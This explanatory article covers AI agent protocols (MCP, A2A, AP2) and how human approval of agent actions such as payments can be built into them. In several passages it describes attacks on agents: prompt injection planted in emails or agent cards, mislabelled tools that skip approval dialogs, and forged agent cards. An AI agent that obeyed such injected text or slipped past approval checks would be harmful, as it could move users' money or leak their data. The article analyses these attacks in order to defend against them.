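# Agent interoperability protocols, 2024 to 2026: the standards contest and the case for building in human oversight

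## What are agent protocols, and why might their early design matter?

Agent interoperability protocols are published rules by which AI agents connect to software tools, to one another and to payment systems. The best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts both. Companies build on these rules so that one firm's agent can use another firm's software without a special arrangement between the two. Some researchers think the protocols could also improve safety, because if every product follows the same rules, those rules could include one under which a person approves what an agent is about to do.

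### Agents, tool calls and specifications

An agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that browses the web for its user, compares prices, picks items and completes the checkout. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from traditional software, which cannot adapt to a vague instruction.

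Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm asks an AI agent to pay a supplier's $4,800 invoice. The request doesn't specify which email holds the invoice, which account to pay from, or whether a colleague paid it last week. The agent settles these questions itself, which makes it both useful and risky. It might pay twice, or pay a forged invoice that carries a fraudster's bank details. Chan and colleagues raise a worse possibility, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads (a "prompt injection") and gets it to drain the user's account.

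The language model inside the assistant produces text and cannot move money on its own. To act, it needs tools, meaning functions that other software offers to it, such as searching a mailbox or making a payment. A tool call is a structured request to run one of these functions. Under MCP each tool has a name and a list of the inputs it accepts, usually with a description, and a call names the tool and fills in the inputs. For the invoice, the core of the call might look like this:

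```json
{ "name": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": { "invoice": "2291", "amount": 4800, "currency": "USD" } }
```

A program at the payment service receives the request, makes the payment and returns a result, which the model reads before it chooses its next action. Before the payment is made, the software could add an approval step, in which it holds the request and asks the bookkeeper to allow or refuse it.

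Programs from different makers can work together only if they agree on the format of requests, replies and error messages. A protocol is that agreement, and a specification is the document that sets it out. Specifications use words in capitals to show how binding each rule is. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, provides the usual definitions. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a valid reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY marks an optional feature, which one vendor can include and another can leave out, though their products still have to work together.

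The current MCP page on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), warns that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call, and the first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), made the same recommendation. Both versions also state that the protocol does not mandate any particular way of involving the user. In the bookkeeper's case, an assistant that sends the $4,800 without asking anyone can therefore still conform to MCP, if its maker had what it considered a good reason.

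Bradner tells authors to use the word MUST sparingly, and only where programs need the rule to work together or where it limits behaviour that could cause harm. Two programs can exchange a payment request with nobody watching, so interoperability doesn't justify making human approval mandatory. Preventing harm might, but Bradner's example is programs resending data over a network, which is quite different from a firm losing money to a forged invoice.

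### 2,000 connectors or 210 implementations

Developers adopted shared protocols mainly to save work. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* says that before MCP, an AI application needed separate integrations for Google Drive, Slack and the design program Figma. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* likewise says that every new data source needed its own integration.

Suppose 10 AI applications each need to work with 200 tools. Without a shared protocol, developers have to write 10 × 200 = 2,000 separate connectors. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the N × M integration problem. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, which makes 10 + 200 = 210 implementations. The gap widens as the field grows, because an eleventh application needs 200 new connectors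 without the protocol and only one implementation with it.

Actual savings are smaller, since few applications need all 200 tools and fully implementing a protocol can take longer than writing one quick connector. Still, a shared protocol requires fewer implementations than separate connectors as soon as two applications each use the same three tools (five instead of six).

Agents that work with one another have a similar problem. Fifty agents form 1,225 possible pairs, and according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in supply chains and financial services were writing custom code for each pairing and starting over with every new vendor.

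The saving depends on people using the same protocol. When an organisation adopts several, *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) reports, its engineers write translation layers to reconcile different message formats, identity checks and ways of finding other agents, and a change in one protocol can force repairs across the rest. If two rival protocols did the same job, each of the 210 programs would have to support both or give up part of its market, which creates strong pressure to settle on one. Building oversight into the winning protocol is appealing because a feature for human approval could then reach all 210 programs without 2,000 separate negotiations.

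### Three kinds of connection

Paying one invoice can involve three kinds of connection. The assistant needs tools, such as the mailbox and the accounting system, and connects to them through MCP. It may also need to ask another agent, such as the supplier's billing agent, whether the invoice is genuine, and it can do this through A2A. Xiong and colleagues explain that an agent on A2A publishes what it can do but need not reveal its plans, tools or prompts. Companies like this privacy when they deal with outsiders, but it makes it harder to establish afterwards what went wrong and who is liable.

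The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is based on the observation that today's payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent starts the payment, the merchant cannot tell whether the user authorised that particular purchase, and nobody has settled who is responsible for a mistake. AP2 adds signed records of what the user authorised.

Each of the three protocols began inside one company and later moved to a shared body. Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025 (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the July 2026 version as the fifth release. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025 (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Google also donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards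 (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*), and PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the handover to late April.

| Protocol | Connects an agent to | First published | Key release | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | tools and data | November 2024, by Anthropic | 2026-07-28, the fifth release | Agentic AI Foundation, since December 2025 |
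| A2A | other agents | April 2025, by Google | 1.0, the first stable version, March 2026 | Linux Foundation, since June 2025; Agentic AI Foundation, since August 2026 |
| AP2 | payment systems | September 2025, by Google | 0.2, April 2026 | FIDO Alliance, since April 2026 |

The protocols complement one another, and AP2 works as an extension of A2A, but a safeguard in one layer does not automatically carry over to the next. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant uses A2A to hand the payment to a specialist finance agent, with a limit of $4,800, and the finance agent then calls a payment tool over MCP. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies the step from A2A to MCP as the difficult one, because someone has to make sure that the limits on the delegation also apply to the resulting tool call.

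### How an early design becomes permanent

A de facto standard is a design that is standard because most people use it, whether or not a law or a standards body has adopted it. American railways had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) attributes the spread of the one that became standard largely to the Union's victory and little to technical merit. Once a design has spread, its installed base (the products, code and trained staff that depend on it) and switching costs (the money and effort of moving to something else) keep it in place. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on economic research going back to the 1980s on how switching costs give suppliers power over customers who cannot easily leave, and how products that gain value with each new user tend to concentrate a market. For agent protocols,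 the installed base includes the registries, development tools and services that companies build around whichever protocol they choose.

The Border Gateway Protocol, which internet networks use to announce which addresses they can reach, is a closer but discouraging precedent. Its original design cannot check whether these announcements are true. Chan and colleagues recount that in 2008 an internet provider in Pakistan, trying to block YouTube within the country, accidentally sent its false route to other networks and took the site down worldwide. Engineers have since designed a verifiable version, but adoption has been slow. A company that leaves a common protocol loses traffic immediately but benefits from the replacement only after enough others have switched.

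Lock-in makes early design important, but it doesn't justify optimism, because it preserves weak rules as readily as sound ones. If the industry settles on protocols that only recommend human approval, that choice could be as hard to reverse as a requirement would be.

### The claim and its four conditions

Gabriel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people were building the foundations of AI agents "right now", and they listed technical standards for interoperability among the possible ways to steer the result. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) compares the period to the early internet, before the big platforms, and predicts that technical standards and the choices of early participants will shape what follows. In its strongest form, the argument is that whoever shapes a protocol early can make human approval part of every later product. The bookkeeper could then buy an assistant from any maker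 and rely on it to stop for approval before sending $4,800, because the protocol every assistant used would require it.

One objection is that companies may build such controls anyway. Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, argues that customers prefer agents they can control, so developers already have good reason to offer limited permissions, previews of actions and ways to undo them. An approval step, unlike a communication protocol, is also useful in a single product even if no competitor has one. The protocol may therefore be the wrong place for these controls. But a protocol has most to add in two situations. The first is when a company's interests differ from its users', where Chan expects gaps such as a default spending limit that is too high. The second is when another organisation needs to know about an approval. A bank cannot see the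 bookkeeper's screen, so her assistant needs an agreed way to tell the bank that she approved the payment.

For the claim to hold, four conditions must all be true. The first is that the protocol can express approval, which requires a message or state that makes software wait for a person, and preferably a record of the person's answer. Existing protocols support this unevenly. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, checked five protocols for six governance functions, including escalation to a human and an audit trail, and found that none covered all six.

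Applications must then implement what the protocol can express. Xiong and colleagues consider MCP necessary for interoperability but incomplete as governance, because businesses that use it still rely heavily on their own approval flows and audits. Commercial motives can also work against the bookkeeper. Chan and colleagues note that social media companies have not given users fine control over sensational content, perhaps because showing less of it would reduce advertising revenue. An AI company that earns money from transactions might be similarly slow to help its customers restrict them.

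The approval step also works only if people use it well. If the assistant asks the bookkeeper about every file it opens, she will probably stop reading the prompts before the forged invoice arrives. Chan and colleagues expect users to ignore warnings that are too frequent or complicated, much as hardly anyone reads terms of service, and they cite research on people's tendency to trust automated systems without checking them. If she approves the payment carelessly, she can be worse off than if there had been no prompt, because the log now shows that she approved it.

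Finally, the design must still be open to change. Xiong and colleagues think it significant that the protocols came under a neutral body early, with lasting procedures for releasing new versions and controlling changes. Yet as developers build more products on a protocol, an approval rule becomes harder to add, even though it would apply to more products.

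## How does the Model Context Protocol work, and where can a person step in?

MCP divides the work among a host, a client and a server. The host is the application a person uses, in this case the bookkeeper's AI assistant. A client inside the host manages the connection to an outside service. The server is the program at the other end of that connection that offers the tools, and here the payment service runs it. The language model only chooses the tool, and the host and its client send the request.

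The client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a format in which each reply repeats the ID of the request it answers. In earlier versions of the protocol, each connection began with a handshake to establish what the two sides supported. According to its changelog, the 2026-07-28 revision removed the handshake, and the client now declares its optional features in every request. One of those features is showing the user a question from the server.

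### Paying the invoice, message by message

The invented messages below follow the specification's format, and all but one leave out the feature declaration for brevity. The client begins by sending a `tools/list` request, and the payment server replies with its tools:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [ {
      "name": "pay_invoice",
      "description": "Pay a supplier from the company account",
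      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "invoice": { "type": "string" },
          "amount": { "type": "integer" },
          "currency": { "type": "string" } },
        "required": ["invoice", "amount", "currency"] },
      "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true } } ],
    "ttlMs": 300000, "cacheScope": "private" } }
```

The host gives the model this description. When the bookkeeper asks for the supplier's bill to be settled, the model finds the email, selects `pay_invoice` and fills in the inputs. At this point the host has the request and the payment service has received nothing, so the host can show a dialog and drop the request if she refuses. If she agrees, or if the host shows no dialog, the client sends the call:

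```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice": "2291", "amount": 4800, "currency": "USD" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": { "form": {} } } } } }
```

The last lines tell the server that this client can show the user a form. The server could pay immediately and return the result. Suppose, though, that its records show no earlier payment to this bank account. It can reply with a question:

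```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_payment": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Pay $4,800 for invoice 2291? This bank account is new.",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } },
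            "required": ["confirm"] } } } },
    "requestState": "v1.9fK2xQ" } }
```

This reply ends the request. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the page that defines the exchange, explains that the server can put everything it needs for resuming into `requestState`, a string that the client must return unchanged. The client shows the bookkeeper the question, then repeats the original call under a new ID with her answer attached:

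```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 8, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice": "2291", "amount": 4800, "currency": "USD" },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_payment": {
        "action": "accept", "content": { "confirm": true } } },
    "requestState": "v1.9fK2xQ" } }
```

The server makes the payment and returns the final result:

```json
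{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 8,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [ { "type": "text", "text": "Paid $4,800. Reference 77310." } ],
    "isError": false } }
```

If the bookkeeper shuts her laptop without answering, the client never sends the second call, and a server that was waiting for her answer doesn't pay, which is a sensible default for a payment. The server's question can also be more useful than the assistant's own dialog, because the payment service has a record of which accounts the firm has paid before.

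### The assistant's own approval step

The recommendation that a person should be able to refuse a tool call has remained in the protocol through every redesign of the message flow. The November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol (2025)) repeats it word for word.

The Model Context Protocol's current page on tools says that clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, and keep a log for audits. Showing the inputs matters because a dialog with the amount and invoice number gives the bookkeeper much more to check than "Allow payment tool?" does. Servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up their outputs, but the page only recommends the client steps that let a person review an action before it happens.

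The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification has a sentence that sounds much stricter, "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but "must" is in lower case, and under the page's own rules such keywords are binding only in capitals. The overview also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommends that developers build consent flows into their applications.

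The concession is accurate, because the dialog happens entirely inside the host program. The `tools/call` message looks the same whether the bookkeeper studied the dialog, clicked "always allow" a month ago or never saw one. The payment service therefore can't identify and reject unapproved calls. Changing SHOULD to MUST would make an assistant without a dialog non-conforming, but somebody would have to inspect the assistant to find out. To check for itself, the service would need evidence of approval in the message, such as the signed records that AP2 uses.

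### Hints about dangerous tools

An assistant that asked about every call would wear the bookkeeper out, so it needs some way to tell a payment from a harmless search. In March 2025 the maintainers added tool annotations, which are labels that a server attaches to its tools. Four of them describe risk:

| Annotation | What it describes | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
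| `destructiveHint` | Its changes can destroy something, as opposed to only adding | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or content | true |

Model Context Protocol (2026), a March 2026 blog post by the project's maintainers, reviews the feature. In its example, a user asks an agent to clean up old files. When the agent tries to use a tool called `delete_file`, the client lists the files in a dialog before deleting anything, whereas a read-only tool from a trusted server might run without a prompt. The default values are cautious, so a client that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous. However, many servers supply no labels, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

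The labels suit tools that change files better than tools that move money. A payment adds an entry to a ledger and deletes nothing, so a payment service could truthfully set `destructiveHint` to false on a tool that empties the account.

A dishonest server is a bigger problem, because each server writes its own labels. A malicious one could mark `pay_invoice` as read-only to avoid the dialog. The specification requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The developer documentation in Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on labels from an untrusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore such labels. The maintainers settled on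 calling all labels hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

This MUST achieves less than it seems to, because somebody still has to decide which servers are trusted. The maintainers report that most clients treat any installed server as trusted. If the bookkeeper installs a malicious server, she has in effect vouched for its labels too. The risky labels are those that mark a tool as safe. A client could reasonably accept a label that marks a tool as dangerous, even from an untrusted server, because a false alarm only adds one unnecessary dialog.

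Labels on individual tools also don't cover the dangers of combining tools. The maintainers cite what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A mailbox tool looks harmless alone, but combined with a second tool, it could let an attacker steal the bookkeeper's files by emailing instructions to her assistant. Richer labels might let the client detect that the assistant has read outside content and require approval for every risky action after that.

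Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March 2026, including one written jointly by people at GitHub and OpenAI. Developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while large companies want more annotations than exist. The project formed a group to work on annotations, and its Model Context Protocol charter says it still plans to address how they should interact with human-in-the-loop requirements. The maintainers advise against relying on annotations for anything that needs a guarantee.

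### When the server asks the question

The form in the invoice example uses elicitation, which lets a server ask the person for information or a decision. Support is optional for both server and client. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), a server MAY send such a question but MUST NOT send one to a client that hasn't declared support. If the bookkeeper's client hasn't, a payment service that requires confirmation would have to refuse the call or reach the bookkeeper another way, perhaps by text message.

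A client that supports elicitation MUST make clear which server is requesting information, offer ways to decline and to cancel, and let the user review and change her answers before sending a form. The maintainers made these user protections mandatory in the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol (2025)). In the June 2025 text, according to a copy kept by Glama, a site that lists MCP servers, they were only recommendations (SHOULD). A developer can still avoid the rules by leaving elicitation out.

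The person's answer is "accept" if she submits the form, "decline" if she refuses, and "cancel" if she dismisses the question without choosing, for instance by closing the window. The server has to handle a refusal, but the specification leaves the details to the server's developer and suggests offering alternatives. After a cancellation the server may ask again later, and the specification allows it to keep asking until it has the information it needs.

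Careless design can make the bookkeeper's answer unreliable. If the payment service gives the `confirm` box a default value of true, clients that support defaults SHOULD tick it in advance, and she can approve the payment by pressing "Submit" without changing the form. If she unticks the box and submits the form, the client returns "accept" with `confirm` set to false, and a server that checks only for "accept" would still pay.

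An approval also has to apply to the right payment. Since the client repeats the whole call, a compromised client could obtain approval for $4,800 and then send back a call for $48,000. The page on multi round-trip requests therefore recommends that the server include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original call's main details in `requestState`, so that it can reject a retry that doesn't match. If the string affects authorisation or business logic, the server MUST also protect it against tampering. A client could still send the same approved call twice, so a server that must act only once has to enforce that itself.

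The harder problem is that the server has no way to verify that a person answered at all. The client writes the "accept" message, and a badly built or deceptive client could write one without showing anyone the question, although that would break the specification.

A second form of elicitation, called URL mode, comes closer to solving this. The November 2025 revision introduced it for passwords, payment credentials and other secrets, which the specification forbids servers to request through an ordinary form. The server sends a web address, and the client must show the full address, get the user's consent, and open the page where neither the client nor the model can read it. The bookkeeper could then approve the payment on the payment service's own website. The server must check that the person who opens the page is the one who started the request, because an attacker could otherwise start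 a request and trick a colleague into completing it.

In URL mode, the client's "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page. Her approval goes from her browser to the payment service, so the assistant can't fake it by inventing a reply. An assistant that also controlled her browser might still click the button, but the client would be breaking the rule about keeping the page out of the assistant's reach.

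### Permission to connect and permission to pay

Before any of this happens, the bookkeeper has probably given her assistant access to the payment service. MCP handles such access with OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person sign in to one service and allow another program to use part of the account. The program receives a token, a digital pass that it presents with later requests. *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, notes that OAuth is optional in MCP and meant for remote servers.

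Consent to the connection covers a category of actions over a period of time. The bookkeeper might allow the assistant to "make payments" on Monday, and on Thursday the assistant could use the same permission to pay a forged invoice. That payment would pass the authorisation check, which according to an Agentic AI Foundation article tests whether "this client" is "allowed to make this call". She needs a separate approval step for the individual action to confirm that the invoice is genuine and that she wants to pay it today.

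The July 2026 revision strengthened the first kind of consent. Clients must now keep each authorisation service's credentials separate and, when a login response identifies the service that issued it, check that identity. These changes make it harder for an attacker to misdirect a login, but they don't give the bookkeeper another chance to review the $4,800.

Narrow permissions can still protect her better than a dialog, because they don't depend on her attention. The protocol allows a server to vary its tool list according to what the user has authorised. If she grants permission only to view invoices, the server can leave `pay_invoice` off the list, and a server with proper access controls will reject any call to it.

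Her employer can add a check between the two sides by routing MCP traffic through a gateway, a program that inspects requests. Since July 2026, requests sent over the web have to carry the tool's name in a header, outside the main message, so the gateway can sort them without reading the rest. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, published by Permit.io, a vendor that sells access-control products of this kind, suggests letting calls to `read_ticket` through and sending calls to `issue_refund` to a person for approval. A server can also mark an input, such as the amount, to be copied into a header if it is a whole number, text or a true-or-false value. The firm could then hold every payment above $1,000, whichever assistant its staff use, as long as the gateway or server checks that the header matches the message.

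### Five revisions and the end of Sampling

Most of these features arrived after the first release, which had the recommendation about refusing tool calls but no annotations and no elicitation.

| Revision | Main changes for human oversight |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | Recommendation that a person can refuse tool calls and Sampling requests |
| 2025-03-26 | Tool annotations |
| 2025-06-18 | Elicitation, with the client's duties to the user as recommendations |
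| 2025-11-25 | Those duties become mandatory; URL mode; experimental support for tasks |
| 2026-07-28 | Questions travel in `input_required` results; Tasks becomes an extension; Sampling deprecated |

Of the features with their own wording on human review, sampling is the only one the maintainers have decided to phase out. It lets a server request output from the host's model. For example, the payment service might have the bookkeeper's assistant read an invoice and compare its bank details with last year's. From the start, the protocol's Sampling page recommended that a person be able to refuse such a request, see and edit the prompt before the model received it, and review the model's response before the server received it.

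Van Gent (2026) makes the case for dropping Sampling in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*. Few clients had implemented it in the eighteen months since its release. Van Gent blames this partly on its complexity, since a correct implementation needs human approval, logic for choosing a model, and security precautions. Servers can instead call an AI company's model directly and control its settings themselves. Sampling also gives attackers a route for prompt injection and data extraction, so removing it should improve security. The proposal also covers Roots and Logging, two other little-used features, and all three remain usable until at least July 2027.

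If the payment service follows this advice and calls a model of its own, the bookkeeper loses the chance to see the prompt, edit it or stop a bad answer from affecting what the service does next. The practical loss is probably small, because few assistants ever offered her that review, and her assistant can still ask her before it calls the payment tool. Removing Sampling also prevents a hostile server from using it to manipulate her assistant's model.

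The reasoning is a little worrying, though, for anyone hoping to build oversight into a protocol. The proposal lists human approval as one of the reasons developers avoided the feature. A safeguard attached to an unpopular feature can disappear along with it, even when nobody objects to the safeguard.

The payment service can still ask the bookkeeper herself, because the protocol keeps elicitation. The maintainers changed only how the question reaches her, and the change matters most when she takes a long time to answer.

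### Approvals that take hours

Under the earlier revisions, a server that needed an answer in the middle of a call sent its own request to the client, and the original call stayed active in the meantime (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the server usually held a network connection open and kept the half-finished operation in memory while it waited for a person to answer. This works when a bookkeeper answers in five seconds, but many networks cut connections that stay open for more than a few seconds, so it works badly when the bookkeeper is away.

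It also worked poorly for large services, which spread requests over many identical machines, because only the machine with the paused operation could finish it. With the 2026-07-28 design, any machine can handle the retry, because the retry contains everything the server needs.

Developers wanted the stateless design mainly for reliability and scale, but it also made approval steps easier to build. In the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, explains that Supabase had long planned to support elicitation in its MCP service but couldn't easily do so because the service ran without sessions. The service can now ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

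A long wait still causes problems. The server SHOULD give `requestState` a short expiry time, so if a bookkeeper checks with a colleague and answers three hours later, the server may reject her approval and the process has to start again. A longer expiry time would also give an attacker who had copied the message longer to reuse it. Meanwhile, the assistant has to store the original call and the `requestState` string safely, and nothing requires it to return to the server.

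The new revision removed the ability to resume an interrupted reply, so if the connection breaks, the client has to send the call again as a new request. If the connection breaks after the server has paid the supplier but before the confirmation arrives, the server could pay twice unless the payment service recognises the duplicate.

The Tasks extension handles long waits better. A server that expects a delay can answer a tool call with a task, which has an ID that the client uses to check on progress. The overview page, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, lists approval gates and review steps among its intended uses. Suppose the firm's finance director must sign off on any payment to a new account. The server could reply:

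```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 8,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "task",
    "taskId": "5b1e0c52-7a0f-4c1b-9a53-d2f60c8e4471",
    "status": "working",
    "statusMessage": "Waiting for the finance director",
    "createdAt": "2026-12-03T15:40:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-03T15:40:00Z",
    "ttlMs": 172800000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 60000 } }
```

This task has a lifetime of 48 hours, and the server suggests that the client check it once a minute with a `tasks/get` request. The bookkeeper can restart her computer without losing the payment, as long as her assistant has saved the ID. If the server needs an answer from her, it changes the status to `input_required` and includes the question in its next reply. The client then sends her answer in a `tasks/update` message without repeating the original call.

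The overview tells developers to present these questions "to the user or model". That wording covers Sampling requests, which a model is supposed to answer, but a hurried developer could read it as permission to let the model approve the payment. The full text of the extension, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, rules this out more clearly by stating that hosts MUST apply the same trust rules to a question inside a task as to an ordinary one.

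Cancelling a task may not stop it. The client can send `tasks/cancel`, and the server must acknowledge the message but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". If the bookkeeper spots the forgery and presses cancel, the assistant may receive an acknowledgement while the payment still goes through. She would need to keep checking the task's status to find out, but the specification lets her client stop tracking the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation.

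A supervisor also cannot use the protocol to see all the tasks awaiting a decision. The November 2025 version had a method for listing tasks, but the maintainers removed it in the redesign. They had a good reason, because a badly built list could have revealed one customer's tasks to another. The finance director now needs the payment service's own website or some other tool to see which payments are pending.

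Tasks was an experimental part of the core protocol in November 2025. Model Context Protocol proposed making it an extension, partly to give it more time to develop independently of the core specification. As an extension, it works only if both sides support it, and support varies among hosts. An assistant can therefore follow the core specification completely and still have no standard way to wait overnight for the director. If the payment service can handle the request only as a task, it must return an error to that assistant, and the supplier isn't paid until someone pays the invoice another way.

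## How does Agent2Agent work, and where can a person step in?

Under MCP, the bookkeeper's assistant chooses the tool and fills in the amount, so it can show her the exact call before sending it. A2A lets one agent hand work to another, which then makes those choices itself. Suppose the bookkeeper's company pays an outside accounting firm to deal with suppliers, and her assistant asks the firm's bookkeeping agent to settle the $4,800 invoice. The firm's agent then calls the payment tool, and she can't see the call.

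### Four objects

*A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), dates the final text of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026 and reduces the protocol to four objects: the Agent Card, the Message, the Task and the Artifact.

An Agent Card is a file that lists an agent's name, address, skills and accepted login methods. The agent's operator usually publishes it at a fixed location on its own web domain, so the assistant can find the accounting firm's card from the domain name alone. The card might list a skill called "Pay a supplier invoice", with a description and some sample requests.

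A Message carries text, files or structured data between the two agents. The assistant, which A2A calls the client, starts the job by sending one. This invented example follows the format in the A2A specification:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": {
    "message": {
      "messageId": "msg-501",
      "role": "ROLE_USER",
      "parts": [ { "text": "Please pay invoice 2291 for $4,800 by Friday." } ] },
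    "configuration": { "returnImmediately": true } } }
```

`ROLE_USER` marks any message from the client, whether a person or a model wrote it, so the accounting firm's agent can't tell from the label whether the bookkeeper has seen the request. In the last line, the client requests an immediate reply, because by default the agent doesn't reply until the work finishes or pauses.

The agent can answer a simple request with a Message of its own. For longer work it creates a Task, which has an ID, a current state and sometimes a history of messages. An Artifact is something the task produces, such as a payment receipt.

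The request has no field for the skill or tool that the assistant wants. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an article from an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, points out that the receiving agent has to work out the operation from the text. This makes automatic checks harder than under MCP, where a gateway can read the tool's name and the amount from fixed fields. A gateway between the assistant and the accounting firm would have to interpret the text of the request.

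### What a signed card proves

The assistant relies on the card to know where to send the invoice, so a forged card is dangerous. Ghumare describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks has identified. In "shadowing", an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so the work goes to the attacker. In "context poisoning", the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions or examples, which the assistant's model then reads.

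Version 1.0 specifies how to sign a card. The operator rewrites the card in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no spare spaces, and signs the result with a private key. The assistant rebuilds the same form from the card it received and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the address since the operator signed, the check fails.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed this exact card, but the holder could be anyone. The signature can include a web address for the public key, so an attacker could sign a fake card and direct the assistant to the attacker's own key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* advises operators to decide which issuers to accept and what happens when a key is revoked. The Agentic AI Foundation advertises signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification", but Ghumare writes on the foundation's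 own website that signing protects the card's integrity and doesn't establish identity.

A signature also can't show that the agent has the skills it advertises or that it will ask for approval before spending money, because a genuine accounting firm can sign the card of a badly built agent.

Operators MAY sign their cards, and clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting a card. An attacker can strip the signature from a copied card and may succeed if the assistant accepts unsigned ones.

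### Task states

Once the accounting firm's agent has created a task, the assistant follows it through its state:

| State | Kind | What it means for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | active | The agent has acknowledged the request |
| `WORKING` | active | The agent is processing the invoice |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | paused | The agent needs information, such as which account to use |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | paused | The agent needs a credential or permission to pay |
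| `COMPLETED` | final | The agent has finished successfully |
| `FAILED` | final | An error ended the task |
| `CANCELED` | final | The task ended early, usually at the client's request |
| `REJECTED` | final | The agent has decided not to do the work |
| `UNSPECIFIED` | unknown | The state is unclear |

A simple task goes from submitted to working to completed. It can pause and resume when the agent has what it needs. A final state is permanent, so if the assistant sends another message to a completed task, it gets an error and has to start a new task. The bookkeeper can ask to cancel a task that is still active or paused, but the specification doesn't guarantee that the cancellation will succeed.

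A person can step in mainly during the two paused states. In the input-required state, the agent asks a question and the assistant replies with a new message that carries the same task ID. The specification calls this "user input", but nothing stops the assistant's model from choosing the account itself.

The authorization-required state is for actions that exceed the agent's own authority. AAuth, a proposal before the IETF (2026), explains why agents need such a pause. Developers of traditional software know in advance which services it will call and which permissions it needs, but an agent discovers its needs during the work, perhaps long after the user has left. The A2A specification gives two examples: an access token for another service, and human approval before a destructive action. The agent MUST change the task's state and, unless the two sides have agreed on another method, explain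 what it needs. When the assistant next checks on the task, it might receive:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "id": "task-a", "contextId": "ctx-2291",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "msg-502",
        "taskId": "task-a", "contextId": "ctx-2291",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [ { "text": "Paying $4,800 to a new bank account needs approval." } ] },
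      "timestamp": "2026-12-03T15:40:00.000Z" } } }
```

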